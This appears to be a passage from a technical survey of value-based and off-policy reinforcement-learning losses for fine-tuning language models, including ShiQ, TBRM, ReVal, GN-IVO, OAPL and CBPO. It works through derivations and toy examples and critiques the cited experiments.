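DPO converged to a different policy, but the test violated DPO's assumptions. The simulated annotator always preferred the arm with the higher reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model that DPO assumes, an arm with reward 2.5 would beat one with reward 2 only 62% of the time, and an arm with reward 2 would beat one with reward 1 about 73% of the time. With enough preferences drawn at those rates, DPO would have the same optimum as ShiQ. When one arm always wins, DPO can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the arms' log-probabilities.

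Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed this in a similar experiment with three actions and a fixed order of preference. With DPO's logistic loss, the policy converged to always choosing the best action, even at β = 1, while some other preference losses kept it closer to the reference. In the bandit here, always choosing the best arm would leave a regret of 0.174, compared with 0.292 for the untrained reference policy. DPO thus fails by regularising too little, because of the certainty of the labels rather than the skewed choice of arms. This can still matter in practice, because a dataset with one judgment per pair doesn't show how close each decision was.

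### A grid with an intermediate reward

The second test involved several decisions. An agent moved up, down, left or right through a 5×5 grid towards a goal in the bottom-right corner. In one version, the only reward was 7, for reaching the goal. In the other, a treasure on an intermediate square was worth 4 and the goal was worth 3, so the total available was again 7. The agent's state recorded whether it had already collected the treasure. Clavier and colleagues used a small linear network with β = 0.1, a discount of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.05 per step.

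The training data mixed good paths from the optimal policy with bad ones from a random policy. DPO and CoPG received these paths in pairs, while ShiQ received them unpaired. When the goal was the only source of reward, all three methods learned to reach it.

In the version with an intermediate reward, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. It first learned to reach the goal, which left a regret of about 4, and then found the intermediate square, which brought the regret close to zero. DPO and CoPG reached the goal but missed the intermediate reward.

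However, the baselines were not given the intermediate reward. Clavier and colleagues say both methods failed because they relied only on trajectories with terminal rewards. ShiQ therefore had more information as well as a different loss. A response-level method can learn to favor a path worth 7 over one worth 3 from the total rewards alone. The experiment confirms that ShiQ can use a reward in the middle of a sequence, but a fair test of credit assignment would give every method the same total rewards and vary only whether it also receives their positions.

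## One squared error per token or one per response

ShiQ adds up rewards and log-ratios along a response, but it still squares a separate error at every token. Yuan and colleagues' Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) adds up the token errors over the whole response and then squares the total, so a response of 1,000 tokens contributes one squared error instead of 1,000.

### Adding the errors before squaring

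TBRM treats the raw logits as action values, measured in units of β. Its error at a single token is the one in the unshaped loss $L_2$, divided by β and with the sign reversed:

$$\delta_t = \ell(s_t,a_t) - \frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{\beta} - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - v_\ell(s_{t+1}).$$

As in path consistency, every value except the one at the prompt cancels in the sum, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{TBRM}}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(v_\ell(x) - \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} + \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

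Only the total reward appears, so it makes no difference how one divides it among the tokens.

Errors within a response can now offset each other. As with ShiQ/tk, adding 10 to both optimal logits after the prefix A in the two-token example does not change the loss, whereas squaring the two errors of AA separately would raise it from 0 to 200. TBRM is right to ignore this change, because it leaves the policy as it was. Yuan and colleagues make the point general with a bound on how far a policy can be from optimal:

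$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\ell) \le 2\beta \max_{\pi \in \{\pi^*,\, \pi_\ell\}} \left|\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\Big]\right|.$$

The right side contains only sums over whole responses. Small errors at every token are therefore sufficient for a good policy but not necessary.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* gives another reason to sum the errors before squaring them. It says TBRM's trajectory-level loss avoids the double-sampling problem, in which an unbiased gradient of a squared Bellman error needs two independent samples of the next state if that state is random. Within a single response, though, the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix, so a token-level loss doesn't have this problem either.

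Training changes both the policy and the value term $v_\ell(x)$. Yuan and colleagues argue for this over freezing the value for a while, as methods with a target network do. Their test case has two choices with rewards of 1 and 0, a regulariser that rewards randomness, β = 0.1, and only two candidate models, one with logits (0, 0) and one with the optimal logits (10, 0). With the value frozen at its starting level of 0.69, the first model has errors of −10 and 0, while the optimal one has errors of −9.3 and −9.3, so training with a frozen value never switches models. TBRM does switch, because its value term rises to 10 together with the logits and both errors vanish. This result depends on allowing only those two models. If the logits could move gradually, raising the probability of the better choice to 90% would reduce the frozen loss from 100 to 91.

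### A loss that moves the model without a reward

When all rewards are zero and the model still equals the reference model, TBRM's error is $v_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the arbitrary level of the logits at the prompt. In the two-token example with zero logits, this error is 0.69. One gradient step of size 0.1 on a stored response AA then lowers its probability from 25% to 21.7%, although its reward is no lower than any other response's.

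Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term calibrated initialisation, criticise TBRM for lacking this property. But they go too far in saying that the reference model is not TBRM's optimal solution when rewards are zero. Setting the error to zero for every possible response gives $\pi_\ell(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(-v_\ell(x))$. Both policies must sum to one over all responses, so $v_\ell(x) = 0$ and the two policies are equal. Clavier and colleagues note that their optimality proof for the response-level loss also holds for the version without the reference shift. TBRM's optimum is therefore correct, and the problem is how training reaches it.

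That approach can still fail on real data, which never covers every response. A model can keep its log-partition at 5 and satisfy the equation by making each stored response $e^5$ times less likely. When Wang and colleagues trained with TBRM and fixed the reward at zero, the KL divergence from the reference model did not converge to zero over 600 steps.

How much this matters depends on β. An initial log-partition of 20 has the same effect on the error as a reward that is wrong by 20β. At β = 0.002, the value Yuan and colleagues used, that is 0.04, which is small compared with the difference of 1 between a right and a wrong answer. At β = 0.02, it is 0.4. On responses sampled from the current model, the unwanted updates to the policy also cancel on average at the start, because every response to a prompt has the same error. They therefore act mainly as noise.

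ReVal, the method of Wang and colleagues, removes the problem by subtracting the reference log-partition:

$$L_{\text{ReVal}}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(v_\ell(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x) + \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

ReVal's loss is the loss of ShiQ/tk, the response-level ablation of ShiQ, divided by β². Dividing by β² does not change the optimum, but it multiplies the gradient by 250,000 at β = 0.002. Under plain gradient descent, lowering β makes ReVal's first updates larger and ShiQ/tk's smaller. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, removes most of this difference.

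Wang and colleagues describe ReVal as combining stepwise and trajectory-level signals. The derivation begins with a shaping term at every token, but those terms and the other intermediate values cancel along the response. The final loss therefore contains a value only at the prompt.

They also tried leaving out the value term, reasoning that it does not depend on the response and so cannot affect the optimal solution. They centred the rewards by subtracting the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. This version worked only at β = 0.2. At β = 0.02, training was unstable and gradient norms reached about 10,000, while ReVal was stable under the same conditions.

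A short calculation suggests why. If half of the reference model's responses are correct, the centred rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. At β = 0.02, the reduced loss pushes each correct response towards a log-ratio of 25, which would make it 72 billion times more likely. But correct responses already have half of the probability, so their combined probability can at most double. At β = 0.2, the target is a factor of 12, which is still impossible but much less extreme. The value term stands for the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so removing it changes the optimum.

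### What the extra equations add

When the only reward comes at the end, ShiQ has an equation for every token and ReVal has one for the whole response. ShiQ's additional equations probably don't teach the model more about which tokens mattered, because each one adds an unknown that can be adjusted to satisfy it. For the equation at position $t$, this unknown is $v_\ell(s_t)$, the level of the logits at that prefix, which does not affect the policy.

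For example, with the dataset that holds only AA, with a reward of 2, and β = 1, adding 2 to both logits at the prompt and to both logits after A makes every ShiQ error zero without changing the policy.

A second response to the same prompt changes this, because two equations now share one unknown. Subtracting one from the other removes the level and leaves a condition on the policy:

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

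The response-level loss already contains this condition. If the two responses also share their first 50 tokens, ShiQ has a pair of equations at each of those prefixes too, but subtracting one equation from the other cancels the log-ratios of the shared tokens and gives the same condition again. If every prefix and token has a separate logit, the same policies therefore bring ShiQ's and ReVal's losses to zero on any dataset. None of these papers tests this argument directly.

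The two losses can still lead to different policies in practice, because gradient descent reaches only one of many solutions. When training starts from the reference model and takes very small steps on AA alone, the probability of AA rises from 25% to about 63% with the response-level loss and about 73% with ShiQ's. Neither run reaches the solution that leaves the policy unchanged, which would be the correct one if the other three responses also earn 2.

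The losses also weight the tokens within a response differently. In ReVal, every token's log-probability receives the same error, much as every token in GRPO receives the same advantage. ShiQ favours later tokens, because token $t$ receives the sum of the errors at all positions up to $t$. For example, a failed response of 1,000 tokens might have a stored value of 0.8 until a mistake at token 400 and zero afterwards. While the policy is still close to the reference model, ShiQ pushes down the first token with a weight of 0.8, and both the mistaken token and the 600 tokens after it with a weight of 320. ShiQ therefore spares the early tokens to some extent but does not isolate the mistake. Isolating it requires other responses that share the beginning and go on to succeed.

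Real networks also can't set the level at each prefix independently. If many prefixes contain the same kind of mistake, shared weights will tend to give them similar values, close to their typical outcome. A response that does better or worse than this leaves an error that training has to reduce by changing the policy. A critic helps PPO in the same way, and this is probably the strongest argument for the token-level loss. ShiQ trains value predictions at every position, whereas TBRM and ReVal train them only at the prompt, where they estimate how hard the problem is.

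Useful learning therefore depends on several responses sharing a prefix or on generalisation from one prompt to another. Yuan and colleagues claim that TBRM needs only one response per prompt, but in their experiments this means one each time a prompt comes up. They trained for 760 steps on 128 prompts at a time, drawn from about 17,400 mathematics problems, so each problem came up between five and six times on average. Most problems therefore had several responses, though these came from different stages of training and were never used together. Generating four responses at each visit raised the larger model's average score by 2.5 points, but it also quadrupled the data. The convergence theorem behind the claim assumes generalisation, since its error bound grows with the number of parameters divided by the number of responses. For a model with 7 billion parameters and fewer than 100,000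 responses, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

In the ablation by Clavier and colleagues, ShiQ/tk performed about as well as the full ShiQ loss on single-turn dialogue with a reward only at the end. This result is consistent with the count of equations.

### Comparing prefixes within a group

Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization (GN-IVO), from Choi and colleagues, learns about prefixes without giving each one its own unknown. For every prompt, it generates a group of $K$ responses with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the previous iteration. It then picks a random position and cuts all the responses off there, which gives prefixes $s^1, \dots, s^K$. In mathematics problems the cut falls between labelled reasoning steps instead of between tokens. The loss is

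$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \ln \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\ell(s^i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s^i \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j/\beta)}.$$

The weights $w_i$ favour prefixes whose responses went on to earn high rewards, and the cross-entropy moves the probability ratios towards them.

The formula for unfinished responses gives $\rho_i = \exp((V(s^i) - V(x))/\beta)$ at the optimum, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference model. Dividing by the sum cancels the intractable $V(x)$ because it is the same for the whole group. GN-IVO therefore does not need a critic or the level of the logits. Choi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the comparison recovers the value of each prefix up to a constant that depends only on the prompt and the position.

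Their proof uses the weights $\exp(R_i/\beta)$ without the denominator, which they add in practice for stability. The denominator can introduce a bias when groups are small. In the two-token example with β = 1, suppose each group has two responses, one beginning with A and the other with B. B always leads to a reward of 1, and A leads to 2 or 0 equally often. On average, the weights in the proof give A a 60.7% share, which is its optimal probability. With the denominator, A's share is 73% when its response earns 2 and 27% when it earns 0, which averages to 50%. The comparison at the first token then shows no advantage for A, even though the model could learn to follow A with the better ending. The bias shrinks as the group grows, since the denominator becomes nearly constant. The method evidently still works despite the bias, because Choi and colleagues found that GN-IVO's lead over GRPO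 was largest in groups of two.

Unlike ShiQ's extra equations, these comparisons constrain the policy, since $K$ prefixes share one unknown. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of prefix comparisons with a variant that compares only complete responses. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the average reward on a helpful-assistant task was 3.37 with prefix comparisons and 2.56 without. On summarisation, where outputs are short, the variant did about equally well, at 3.40 against 3.35. These results do not contradict ShiQ's ablation, because GN-IVO compares prefixes from newly generated groups, while ShiQ trained on a fixed dataset in which responses to a prompt may share little beyond the prompt itself.

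### Response length and reference resets

Wang and colleagues chose a smaller β for longer responses. At ReVal's optimum, the log-ratios of a correct and an incorrect response to the same prompt differ by 1/β. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote about 5,000 tokens per response, they set β to 0.002, which makes the difference 500, or 0.1 per token. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that wrote about 600 tokens, they set it to 0.02, which makes the difference 50, or about 0.08 per token. This keeps the average change per token roughly constant. When they varied β for the larger model, a value of 0.2 kept it close to the reference model, while 0.002 let it move so far that training eventually collapsed.

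Even with a suitable β, the larger model stopped improving after about 200 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing log-ratio. As correct responses become more likely than they were under the reference model, their log-ratios approach the target of R/β and the error shrinks. The remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with the current one, which resets the log-ratios to zero. Resetting every 200 steps worked better than every 50 or 400 steps. With resets every 400 steps, the score rose noticeably around step 400.

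The KL penalty itself does not easily explain the stall. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 solves it almost every time, with a KL penalty of only 0.09. The model more likely stopped well short of this optimum because the training signal had faded.

Resets also change the objective. If the model reaches the optimal policy before a reset, the next optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2R/\beta)$, the same as halving β without a reset. Three resets could weaken the pull towards the original model by a factor of four. The effect is stronger in GN-IVO because it updates $\pi_{\text{old}}$ after every iteration, and Choi and colleagues add a separate penalty for moving away from the initial model. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise measures its action values as changes from the previous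 policy, so they start near zero.

### Failed responses

Wang and colleagues also argue that ReVal makes poor use of failures. For a response with zero reward, the error is

$$v_\ell(x) - v_{\text{ref}}(x) + \ln \frac{\pi_\ell(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and they conclude that training pulls the policy back towards the reference model instead of making the wrong answer less likely. But only the sum has to reach zero. At the optimum, the difference between the two log-partitions is V(x)/β, which is positive whenever some response earns a positive reward and none earns a negative one. The log-ratio of a failed response must then be negative by the same amount. In the two-token example, AB has zero reward and falls from 25% to 7.2%. For a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, at β = 0.02, the log-ratio of a failure is −47.7, so failures all but disappear.

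Their description does fit the start of training, when failures have no effect in ReVal, as in ShiQ, until the model has learned from successes. The delay could be long. In the example, the log-partition at the prompt has to rise by 47.7, and nothing at the later positions contributes to it directly, while the log-probabilities of hundreds of tokens can change to reduce the same error. The paper's gradient formula doesn't show this because it leaves out the change in $v_\ell(x)$. While the value lags behind, training lowers the probability of failures too little, and could well raise a failure's probability back towards the reference level. Each reset of the reference model also discards whatever value the logits have accumulated.

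Centring the rewards pushes failures down from the start. If half the responses are correct, failures have a reward of −0.5, and the log-partition has to rise by only 24 instead of 49. Since centring leaves the optimal policy unchanged, any benefit must come from easier training. Wang and colleagues found that centred rewards outperformed rewards of 0 and 1. Rewards of +1 and −1 can also push failures down from the start, but they sometimes made performance worse. These rewards double the gap between right and wrong answers, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, so the comparison does not show whether the negative reward or the weaker regularisation was responsible.

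## Learning from data the model did not just generate

Training text can differ from what the current model would write for several reasons, some harder to deal with than others. A fixed dataset gains no new responses, so if training makes the model overrate some kind of answer, nothing in the data corrects the mistake. A replay buffer stores the model's own earlier responses and adds new ones during training, so an overrated answer soon appears with its true reward. Another source of difference is lag, where the copy of the model that generates text is one or more updates behind the copy being trained.

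A method that works on data generated by the model a few updates earlier may still fail on a fixed dataset, so it matters which case an experiment tested.

### Importance weights and response length

To correct a policy gradient for responses that another policy $\mu$ wrote, importance sampling multiplies each response's contribution by its importance weight,

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

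The result is correct on average as long as $\mu$ gives some probability to everything $\pi$ might write. But high variance is a problem, because the weight is a product with one factor per token.

Suppose the old model chose evenly between two tokens at every position, and the current model chooses one of them 60% of the time. The factors are 1.2 for that token and 0.8 for the other. The average weight is 1 at any length, but the average squared weight is $1.04^T$ for $T$ tokens. Weighting therefore divides the useful size of a dataset by roughly $1.04^T$.

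| Current probability (was 50%) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 2.7 | 21,000 | about 10⁴³ |
| 60% | 50 | about 10¹⁷ | about 10¹⁷⁰ |

With a shift to 60%, a typical 1,000-token response has a weight of about one billionth. The average of 1 comes from extremely rare responses with enormous weights, which no real dataset would contain.

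Practical systems therefore weight each token by its own ratio only. This corrects for the old model having chosen that token, but not for it having written the prefix before the token and the continuation that determined the reward. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) bounds the resulting gradient error by an expression proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the absolute log-ratios along the response. The clipping in PPO and GRPO also removes the learning signal from some of the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. Both shortcuts reduce variance but add bias, which grows as the data gets older.

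### Why a value-based loss needs no weights, and when it does

Path consistency holds for each response separately, so under the optimal policy every squared error is zero. If the data came from a different source that produced one of the responses nine times as often, that response's error would count nine times as much but would still be zero. The optimal policy therefore minimises the loss whatever the mix of responses.

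The argument holds only if the loss is exactly zero at the right policy and nowhere else. This requires data covering every response the reference model can produce, a network that can represent the optimal logits, and an optimiser that finds them. If any of these is missing, the learned policy can depend on where the data came from.

Real datasets never have full coverage, and the gaps leave part of the policy undetermined. A dataset with only AA and AB determines the choice after A, at 88% for a second A, but not how often to begin with A. The result of training then depends on the starting point and on how the network generalises.

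A network that cannot represent the solution must make some errors, and the data determines which ones. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between two equally common prompts. The one-token answer A earns 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other, while B earns 0.5 on both, so A and B are equally good on average. But if 90% of the As in the data are on the prompt where A earns 1, the fitted value of A is 0.9. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the trained model answers A 98% of the time. If 90% of the As are on the other prompt, the fitted value is 0.1 and the model answers A 2% of the time.

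Stopping training too early can do as much damage. In the three-armed bandit on which Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ, the fully trained policy picks the worst arm only 3.5% of the time, even when that arm makes up 90% of the data. During training, however, that arm's logit rises much faster than the others. After 100 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the average loss, the policy picks the worst arm 57% of the time, up from 33% at the start. Nobody trains a large language model until every error is zero, so the finished model may well still show this kind of transient effect.

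### What TBRM's theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove a bound that puts numbers on these conditions for TBRM, whose loss squares the summed error of a whole response. Let $n$ be the number of stored responses, $T$ the maximum length, $d$ the number of parameters and $\varepsilon$ the gap between the loss reached in training and the lowest possible loss. With high probability, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

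$$\sqrt{T\,C\left(\beta^2\varepsilon + \frac{T^2 d}{n}\right)}, \qquad C = 1 + \max_{\pi,\,t}\ \chi^2\big(d_t^{\pi} \,\|\, d_t^{\mu}\big),$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $d_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of the prefix and token at position $t$ when $\pi$ writes, and $\chi^2$ is a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The coverage coefficient $C$ equals 1 if the data matches every policy the network can represent, and it is infinite if one of those policies can write something the data never would. In words, the policy is nearly optimal if the optimiser did its job, the data is plentiful relative to the size of the network, and the author of the data was likely enough to write whatever the network might come to write.

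The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the optimal action values, that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the weights, and that the responses are independent samples from a single policy. The last assumption fits a fixed dataset better than a replay buffer, where each response depends on what the model learned from earlier ones. The theorem permits arbitrary old data, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this, because they trained on newly generated responses at every step.

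Researchers had a reason to expect a much worse bound. The loss controls a squared sum under the data's distribution, while the quality of a policy depends on the sum under its own. Converting one into the other for whole responses seems to bring back the product of all the token ratios. Yuan and colleagues avoid the product by splitting the sum. At each prefix, let $\bar f(s)$ be the total error still to come, on average, if $\mu$ continues. If $f(s_t,a_t)$ is the error at one token, then

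$$\sum_t f(s_t,a_t) = \bar f(s_1) + \sum_t \big(f(s_t,a_t) + \bar f(s_{t+1}) - \bar f(s_t)\big).$$

Each term in the second sum is a surprise, the change in the expected total after one more token. Under $\mu$, a surprise averages zero given everything before it, so after squaring all the products of different terms vanish on average, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_t f\Big)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\bar f(s_1)^2\big] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\text{surprise}_t^2\big].$$

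If the squared total is small, every surprise must therefore be small. Each surprise can then be transferred from $\mu$ to $\pi$ using only the mismatch at its own position, and the transfer penalties add across positions instead of multiplying.

This is a real saving in a maze, where many routes lead to the same square and two policies can take different routes yet visit the same places about equally often. For text it mostly disappears. A prefix contains its whole history, so the prefix and token at the last position are the entire response. The mismatch there satisfies

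$$1 + \chi^2\big(d_T^{\pi} \,\|\, d_T^{\mu}\big) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w(y)^2\big],$$

which is the average squared importance weight from the table above. In the example with a shift to 60%, $C$ is at least 10¹⁷ for responses of 1,000 tokens. Squaring the sum adds no exponential cost of its own, but the coverage coefficient can already grow exponentially with length.

Importance sampling multiplies every gradient by weights that can be large, so their variance disrupts training directly. TBRM does not use these weights in training. They appear only in a worst-case bound, which allows for the network's remaining errors to fall exactly on the responses missing from the data. A network that generalises sensibly may do far better than this bound. The theorem therefore explains why TBRM can work on text from other sources, but experiments are needed to measure how well it works.

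### ReVal's replay buffer

Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on ReVal, the response-level loss that measures the value of the prompt against the reference model's. Each iteration generates 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 prompts, and adds them to a buffer that holds 5,120. The model then makes two updates, each on 1,024 responses drawn at random from the buffer. The oldest responses drop out after five iterations. On average a response is used twice, but about 11% are never used. The data is never more than about ten updates old, so this is a milder test than training on a fixed dataset.

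To test the effect of more reuse, Wang and colleagues trained separately on a hard, a medium and an easy problem, which the initial model solved in 10%, 40% and 68% of attempts. They compared one, two, four and eight ReVal updates per round of generation with GRPO, which generated new responses for every update. ReVal reached a score of 95 sooner than GRPO, by a factor of 3.6 on the hard problem (9 steps against 33), 4.1 on the medium one and 5.2 on the easy one.

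These factors compare numbers of steps rather than training time. If a step is one round of generation, nine rounds with eight updates each make 72 updates, more than twice as many as GRPO needed. That would still be worthwhile where generation is slow. The number of steps saved grows with difficulty, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reuse helps more on harder tasks, but the speed-up is smallest on the hard problem. A larger weakness in the design is that GRPO was run without reusing data. Without a run of GRPO with eight updates per round, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the value-based loss and how much from the additional updates.

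In a more realistic setting, with the full set of training problems but only one response per prompt, ReVal with eight updates per round needed 470 rounds of generation to reach its target, on average over seven benchmarks, while GRPO needed 580. This 19% reduction is far smaller than one might expect from the single-problem results. Wang and colleagues report that training time fell from 7.5 to about 6.2 hours, which is hard to reconcile with their figures of 36.8 seconds for generation and 2.8 seconds for an update. If the 36.8 seconds cover a whole round, ReVal's 470 rounds with eight updates each would take 7.7 hours, and GRPO's 580 rounds with one update each would take 6.4 hours. On those figures, reuse would save time only with about four or fewer updates per round, so the saving in generation is better established than the saving in time.

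### Policy gradients on reused responses

Several groups have instead tried to make policy gradients work with older data. Li and colleagues' method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), randomly accepts or rejects each stored token. The probability of acceptance is the token's importance ratio divided by the largest ratio among the likely tokens at that position. Accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution, so SIS gives them a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their ratio as the weight.

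This changes the expected gradient in the earlier example of a shift from 50% to 60%, although Li and colleagues state that the expected gradient stays the same. The favoured token has the largest ratio, so it is always accepted and gets a weight of 1. The other token is accepted two thirds of the time and otherwise gets a weight of 0.8, for an average of 0.93. After weighting, the favoured token makes up 51.7% of the data instead of 60%. The rejected tokens no longer follow the old model's distribution, so their old ratios do not correct them properly. At least in this example, SIS lowers the variance mostly by leaving out most of the correction.

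Adding SIS to GRPO still raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 52.6%. Adding it to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that seeks out groups containing both successes and failures, raised accuracy from 51.2% to 55.1%. When Li and colleagues reused each batch for 4, 8 and 16 updates, accuracy remained higher with SIS than without it, but fell with more reuse in both cases.

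*Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAPO, a method that is more selective about what to reuse. Each training batch starts with new responses to problems that the model sometimes solves. It also includes new attempts at problems the model previously failed, if those attempts have improved. Any remaining space goes to stored responses from the three most recent steps, with importance ratios computed from saved probabilities. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.6% for GRPO and 54.2% for DAPO. BAPO generated 733,000 responses, slightly more than GRPO's 677,000 but far fewer than DAPO's 1.9 million.

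Most of this benefit seems to come from reusing problems rather than responses. On an arithmetic puzzle, BAPO scored 60.3% and GRPO 49.4%. Without new attempts at problems it had previously failed, BAPO scored 47.8%, slightly below GRPO, even though it still reused stored responses. Without the stored responses, it scored 51.6%. The experiment is good evidence for retrying hard problems, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy gradient can learn from text that is hundreds of updates old.

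### How much value learning does reuse require?

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) study updates that multiply each response's log-probability gradient by a weight and by its return minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. They show that when another policy generated the data, such an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged in only two cases. At the optimum, either the weights are importance weights for the whole response, or the return includes the KL penalty and the baseline equals the soft value of the prompt.

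The two-token example shows why. With the penalty included, every response has a return of 1.240 at the optimum. Subtracting a baseline of 1.240 leaves zero for each, so it doesn't matter how often each response appears. Without the penalty, the returns are 2, 0, 1 and 1. No baseline makes all of these zero, and only reweighting can make their effects cancel.

At the optimum, the average regularised return of any group of responses to the prompt equals the soft value, so a group average can serve as the baseline. This removes the need for a separate value network and for values of unfinished responses. However, the result covers only the optimum, and an update that leaves the optimal policy unchanged may still fail to reach it. For the group-average version, Cao and colleagues prove a bound that again requires data covering every policy the network can represent.

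They also found that lowering the baseline by a constant weakens that requirement. This adds a little ordinary next-token training on the stored responses to each update, which keeps the model closer to text that the data covers, a strategy known as pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. The data then only has to cover one good policy, and the trained model is guaranteed to do about as well as that policy. A fixed dataset is much more likely to meet this condition.

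The most striking results with old data come from a method that estimates the value of the prompt instead of learning it. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced OAPL, which minimises

$$\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)} - \big(R(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \ln \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \exp\big(R(x,y_i)/\beta\big).$$

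The reference model is $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, the lagging copy that generated the $K$ responses. OAPL's equation is the same as ReVal's, except that an estimate from the $K$ responses replaces the log-partitions. OAPL periodically copies the trained weights to the generating model and empties the buffer, because the estimate is valid only for responses from a single reference model. ReVal instead learns its value and can keep older responses when the reference model changes.

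Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With OAPL, they let the copy generating the data fall up to 50 updates behind the model being trained. OAPL beat GRPO with importance sampling on three sets of competition problems, although GRPO's data was at most one iteration old. OAPL training also remained stable with a lag of 100 updates. Responses became much less varied during training with GRPO but not with OAPL, which probably helped OAPL when the test allowed several attempts per problem.

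For programming, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 14-billion-parameter model. They generated eight responses to each problem and trained the model on them for one pass of about 400 updates, without generating new ones. They then used the resulting model to generate responses to 4,000 problems and trained it on those for four passes. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 counting its shorter early responses as half. Ritter and colleagues used scores on the test problems to choose the best of four checkpoints, which favours OAPL a little, but hardly enough to explain a threefold difference in data.

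Theory does not fully explain why OAPL tolerates old data. The argument that it does not matter what generated the data requires $\hat V$ to be the soft value for the same β as in the loss, but Ritter and colleagues used different values for the two. In mathematics, they tried 1 and 5 for the estimate and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. Suppose half the responses are correct. With β = 1 the estimate is 0.62, whereas the soft value at β = 0.01 is 0.99. Reaching zero loss would then require making correct responses $e^{38}$ times more likely, the same kind of impossible target as in ReVal without its value term. Training cannot get close to zero loss, so the result must depend on the learning rate, the number of updates and the mix of responses.

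In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (CBPO), Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep a single β and a fixed reference model. Before training, CBPO samples 24 answers to each problem from the reference model and uses their rewards to estimate the constant $Z(x)$, which then stays fixed. The target for a response's log-probability is $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + R(x,y)/\beta - \ln \hat Z(x)$, regardless of the response's source. One buffer can therefore hold correct and incorrect solutions from a larger model, the reference model's answers and everything the model generates during training. Cheng and colleagues note that only the target is independent of the source, which still determines which responses are in the buffer and how much each kind counts.

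The CBPO experiments also included a direct comparison with TBRM, which learns the prompt's value. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same generation budget, CBPO without the larger model's solutions averaged 42.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, slightly above TBRM's 42.3%. Both beat the on-policy baseline, DAPO, which trained only on new responses and averaged 41.4%. Adding the larger model's solutions raised CBPO's average to 44.6%. In a separate test, keeping old responses in the buffer raised the score by 1.9 points.

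The estimate can miss rare successes because it uses a small sample. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 79% chance that all 24 attempts fail. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the loss would then train the model to make any correct answer found later 22,000 times more likely, although making all correct answers 100 times more likely would already bring their total probability to 1. A frozen estimate keeps this error throughout training, while a value stored in the logits can improve as successes appear in the data. Learned values should therefore have their clearest advantage on problems that the initial model rarely solves, but the comparison by Cheng and colleagues does not separate those problems from the rest.

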